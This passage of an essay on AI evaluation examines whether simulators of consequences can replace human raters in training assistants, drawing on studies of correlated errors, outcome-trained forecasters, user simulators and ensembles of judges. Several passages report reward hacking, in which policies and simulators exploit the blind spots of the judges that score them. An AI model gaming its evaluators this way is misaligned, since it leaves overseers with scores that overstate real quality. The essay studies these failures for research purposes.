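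Suppose both error rates halve in the next generation while the correlation doubles to 0.5. Shared errors fall from 5% to 3.8%, so users are better off. Yet the simulator is a less effective check, because it now misses 38% of the policy's errors, up from 25%. That may be acceptable for televisions, but a developer who relies on the simulator to catch rare, serious mistakes should care more about the share it misses than about the drop in shared errors.

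The same paper gives some reason to put accuracy ahead of independence. Reading a model's internal activations instead of its written answer cut the share of false claims on which models wrongly agreed from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because there were fewer errors, though they were no less correlated than before.

Estimates of how strongly models' errors correlate vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging the three models would reduce error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. I think this figure exaggerates the models' shared blind spots, because all forecasts of an event are compared with the same outcome, and the randomness in that outcome adds the same error to each. For example,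 two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, and their errors would correlate perfectly.

Estimation questions, whose answers are facts rather than chance events, avoid that problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates. Errors from different models still correlated at 0.59, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key would also make errors correlate, but removing the suspicious questions changed the result little.

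### The newest model in both roles

The simplest way to make the simulator improve as fast as the model it judges is to use the newest model to simulate the consequences of its own advice. The simulator then has the same knowledge as the policy, and each new generation of the model provides a better simulator with no extra work. *RLHS* explicitly allows this, and in the shop experiment it worked nearly as well as using a much larger world model.

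It worked because the policy had the necessary facts. A copy of the chatbot, given television B's listing and no reason to make a sale, could expose the false 8K claim. Using one model in both roles is therefore a reasonable defence against a policy that misrepresents the information it has.

It does little about honest mistakes. Suppose the model's training data ended before the main industry in Leeds began to shrink. The model recommends the job when it acts as the policy, then describes a promotion in the second year when it acts as the simulator. In the formula above, a simulator that shares all the policy's beliefs has $e_s = e_p$ and $\phi = 1$, so it misses every error. The household-game experiments gave an early sign of this, since the models' simulations of their own actions didn't improve individual decisions.

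A capable model from another developer might have similar knowledge but make somewhat different mistakes, though it is unclear how much this helps. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the pairs of models that seemed to generate text most differently had about half as much excess overlap in their failures as the most similar pairs. But in the study of rough estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than models from different families.

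Mixing simulators can bring simulated users closer to real ones. When Mehri and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the user in some conversations and GPT-5.4 in the rest, the divergence from real coding users fell from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing two simulators that behaved alike brought no benefit, and most of the 24 simulators behaved alike.

Combining models can't supply a fact that all of them lack. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on a set of largely solved tests, all the models in a pool were wrong together on 3.3% of questions. The average correlation between pairs of models would suggest about 0.1%, although the paper cautions that this simple comparison overstates the difference. For questions that all the models get wrong, a rater who has worked in Leeds may be a better check than a second simulator.

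## Are simulator errors easier to find and correct than rater errors?

A rater who has worked in Leeds may know something that every simulator lacks. But developers would struggle to tell how far to trust that rater's forecasts, because ordinary feedback records only the final choice. With a simulator, they can store the forecast as text, rerun the simulation and compare the forecast with what happens. Moving the evaluator's error into a simulator could therefore be progress even if the error stays the same size, provided that someone checks the forecasts.

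### Asking the same question twice

The simplest way to check a forecaster is to ask the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare pairs of AI answers and repeat the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is close to chance.

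Most preference data don't allow even this check. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets open to analysis typically contain a prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. If a label looks odd, nobody can tell from these whether the rater was tired, misread the answer or expected the job in Leeds to go badly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items in a later session, rewording others and randomising their order. These checks expose unstable judgements but miss a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

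A simulator with fixed settings can also return the same wrong forecast every time. Repeatability is useful mainly because it lets developers change one fact at a time. They can simulate the move to Leeds with and without the user's ill father, average several runs of each, and attribute the difference to him. Raters would remember the first version when reading the second, so the same experiment on people needs two groups, and differences between the groups make the result less clear.

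### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A fair objection to simulators is that nobody knows why a language model makes a particular prediction. The model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this. But when Wu had the models state their first choice without any reasoning, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. It had apparently been checking the claim against its own earlier text rather than relying on self-knowledge.

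People do little better by this standard. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist. In Wu's own test with swapped choices, one participant chose an answer explaining the link between Lucifer and the planet Venus, then praised the answer they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

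So difficulty in tracing causes is no reason to prefer raters. Simulators and raters differ more in their forecasts, because a simulator writes its forecast out, for example that rent will take 45% of the user's salary and that she will leave within a year. Developers can check each claim without knowing what produced it.

Raters could also write down their forecasts, as people do on forecasting sites. That would make human errors much easier to find, though it would slow down every rating. A simulator that writes a vivid story without giving any probabilities loses much of its advantage over raters.

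### Training a forecaster on what happened

Once forecasts are explicit, developers can train on their accuracy. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with news events:

1. They froze a collection of news articles at a time $t$ and generated a yes-or-no question about something that would be settled later.
2. The *predictor*, Qwen3-32B, saw only material published by time $t$. It reasoned and then gave a probability $p$ that the event would happen.
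3. The *resolver*, a separate language model that never changed, read later sources and decided whether the event had happened. It never saw the prediction.
4. The predictor received a reward based on $p$ and the outcome $y$, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

The events took place after the predictor's original training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The reward was the log score:

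$$\text{reward} = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

A forecast of 0.9 earns −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, so a confident wrong forecast loses heavily. If the true probability is $q$, the expected reward for forecasting $p$ is $q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = q$. The predictor therefore gets the highest expected reward by reporting its actual probability estimate.

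Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 questions and tested on later ones, including 293 that people had written for Metaculus. The table gives the Metaculus results. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies of events. Lower is better for both.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
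|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.22 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 0.211 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 |

Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the model was nearly useless before training. Much of the gain came from better calibration. Shifting the untrained model's probabilities to match the observed frequencies would have lowered its score on these questions by at least 0.047 (the square of its calibration error), about 70% of the improvement. This is encouraging for repairing simulators, because a single adjustment can correct this kind of error in all of a simulator's forecasts.

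Turtel and colleagues argue that real outcomes provide information that a model judge can't. A judge that scores a forecast immediately uses the same information the predictor had, and its biases can pass into the reward. The resolver uses articles published after the prediction, so it adds new evidence.

The resolver is still a language model and can misread that evidence. Turtel and colleagues say that its mistakes only add noise because it doesn't see the forecasts. That doesn't hold if the mistakes follow a pattern. A resolver that often missed events with little press coverage would train the predictor to give such events low probabilities, even without seeing the forecasts.

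### Advice that nobody gave

A model's prediction doesn't usually affect the result of an election, but an assistant's advice does affect what happens to the user. If an assistant told a user to stay where she was, there is no record of what would have happened if it had told her to move to Leeds.

Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, faced this problem with a sales assistant. Each of their records contained a question, the assistant's answer and the user's reaction. Once they changed the answer, the recorded reaction no longer applied, so they kept the old answers and trained a system to predict the reactions. A language model followed written rules for judging whether a user would consider their issue resolved. When it made mistakes, another model proposed changes to the rules, and they kept a change only if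 it improved accuracy on conversations held back for testing.

The rules came to include sensible distinctions, such as that "OK" may mean only that the user has received the message. The predictor was more than 75% accurate on a test set divided about equally between resolved and unresolved cases. Zhao and Jiang warn that this does not show that it is good enough to optimise new answers safely. Its accuracy may fall as the answers change, and the new answers may be rated well because of its mistakes. They still want the final version judged by people or in a controlled online test.

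They also left out users whose silence was ambiguous, some of whom may have given up in frustration. A follow-up survey about Leeds would have a similar gap if the people whose move went worst were the least likely to reply.

The direct way to fill in missing outcomes is to give the new advice to some users, chosen at random, and see how they fare. Choosing at random also helps separate the effect of the advice from differences between the users who receive it and those who don't. But such a trial brings back the ethical problems and the delay that make real hindsight scarce. The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or weeks, whereas by the time the results of a career move are clear, the assistant may be giving different advice. Asking after a month whether the user took the job would be faster, but that matters less than how the job turned out.

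Rare harms may not appear in a sample of outcomes. If a piece of advice seriously harms one user in 10,000, a sample of 5,120 outcomes would contain no such case 60% of the time, though the advice would harm about 100 people in every million. Turtel and colleagues also restricted probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so their predictor could not have expressed a risk that small. Raters have the same trouble with rare harms, since few will ever have seen one.

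### Changing every later forecast

When developers find an error that many raters make, they can rewrite the instructions and retrain the raters, but each rater will apply the correction differently and the old ratings will stay as they are. If developers fix an error in a simulator, the correction affects every new simulation, and they can rerun the old ones.

Correcting a simulator may not require retraining it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a world model that predicts the results of AI experiments from a set of past results in its prompt. The researchers run a few of the current policy's top-rated proposals for real and add the outcomes to that set. The new evidence therefore covers the proposals the policy now favours, where exploitation is most likely. Mao and colleagues' selective checks in WebShop, by contrast, corrected individual labels but left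 the simulator unchanged.

User models can improve in this way too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users. One simulator was an ordinary model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had written to chatbots. The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants.

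The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original assistant, so people noticed no improvement from training. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. In separate automated tests, making the fine-tuned simulator larger improved the assistant further, but making the role-playing one larger did not. Fine-tuning on human data thus corrected a flaw in the simulator that increasing its size did not. However, the participants were judging conversations, so their preferences don't show whether following the assistant's advice left anyone better off.

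Testing an assistant with a different simulator is an easy way to detect whether it has adapted to the quirks of the one it trained with, as long as the two don't share those quirks. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with role-players. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar failure in an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied. The agent earned high rewards in training but did worse when other models played the user. A more varied simulator reduced the problem.

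### A judge for the simulator

Real messages can show a simulator how people write, but someone has to decide whether a new simulated message is realistic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, gave this job to a large language model. The judge reads a person's earlier messages and then two replies, one from that person and one from the simulator. It gives a score $s$ from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the simulated reply seems much more likely to be the real one. The simulator's reward is

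$$\frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 exists because simulators in preliminary runs learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than replies written by people. With the cap, going beyond 5 earns nothing extra.

Wang and colleagues then asked people to pick out the real reply. People chose the simulated reply 57% of the time (±5 points) in chat conversations and 50% of the time on Reddit. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time, so the higher rate in chat suggests that the simulator had learned what people expect a user to sound like, which may differ from how users write. Wang and colleagues count the chat result as a success, and the simulator did beat its rivals.

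Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator may exploit any systematic blind spots in its judge. This is the original problem again, except that the model being trained is now the simulator, and its reward still comes from an evaluator that makes errors.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that a judge's errors on a few training answers can change how a model responds to new questions. Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a language model judging the answers. The training set contained twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. A strict judge rejected eleven of them. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of such capitals in new questions, although it had known them all before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused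 capitals right.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another set of verdicts and changed only the twelve about former states. The model refused 5% of the questions about capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. The loss did not show in accuracy or the overall refusal rate. By contrast, when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model mostly memorised that answer and applied nothing from it to new questions.

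A judge of simulated users could similarly doubt that people who ignore good advice are realistic. The simulator would then stop producing them, and an assistant trained against it would get no practice with them. Yue and Vance could find their blind spot because capitals have known answers. To find this one, researchers would need records of what real users did, sorted by kind of user, because an overall realism score could look fine even with these users missing.

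### When simulators disagree

If developers can't check a prediction against reality, they can at least ask several simulators and distrust the outcomes on which they disagree. The idea comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. *MOPO* (2020) trained several such models on recorded data and reduced the predicted reward wherever they were uncertain:

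$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the average predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is the largest uncertainty estimate from any of the models, and $\lambda$ controls how cautious the agent is. This reduces the agent's incentive to go where its models are uncertain.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The same rules would work for simulators. Suppose five simulators value the move to Leeds at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4, and staying put at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

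| Rule | Move | Stay | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | Move |
| Lowest score | −0.40 | 0.40 | Stay |
| Mean minus variance | 0.29 | 0.50 | Stay |

The cautious rules give weight to the one simulator that predicted a bad outcome. If that prediction is wrong, the user misses a good job. Five scores also give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71% according to Hahami and colleagues.

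Penalising uncertainty made almost no difference in a test with language models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The plain mean of their scores picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the rule that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty did so for 13. The model writing the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this test could easily have missed a modest benefit. More worryingly, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when several models graded a policy's maths answers together, the reward kept rising late in training while true accuracy fell, much as it had with one grader. The policy had apparently found wrong answers that all the graders scored highly.

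These were evaluators of text and did not simulate consequences, but the underlying difficulty is the same. Write simulator $j$'s score for an outcome as $V + c + u_j$, where $V$ is the true value, $c$ is an error that all the simulators share and $u_j$ is that simulator's own error. The difference between two simulators' scores is $u_j - u_k$, so $c$ cancels. If the individual errors are independent and equally large, the mean of $J$ simulators has an error variance of

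$$\operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Adding simulators shrinks the second term but not the first. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error, because different true values with compensating shared errors would produce exactly the same scores. Recovering it therefore requires outside evidence of quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that training on a growing ensemble with a shared bias leads towards the policy that the bias favours.

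Different models' errors often correlate, so agreement between simulators is weak evidence that they are right. In the capitals experiment, the judges agreed on wrong verdicts. Even a majority vote of five rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers, and the two models trained on that vote refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) observed the same failure in world models for a simulated robot that pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery after training three predictors, the predictors' errors about the block's position grew to 2.79 times their previous size, while their disagreement fell to 0.77 times its earlier level. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. All three predictors made little use of how the block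 had responded to earlier pushes, so none detected the new floor. Khan and Šiljak expect a more diverse set of predictors with this flaw to do no better.

Comparing each prediction with what the camera recorded next did reveal the change, because the discrepancy roughly doubled. The equivalent for the user in Leeds would be asking her after a month whether her rent, hours and commute match the simulation. Her answers could improve the simulator for the next person, but she would already have moved.
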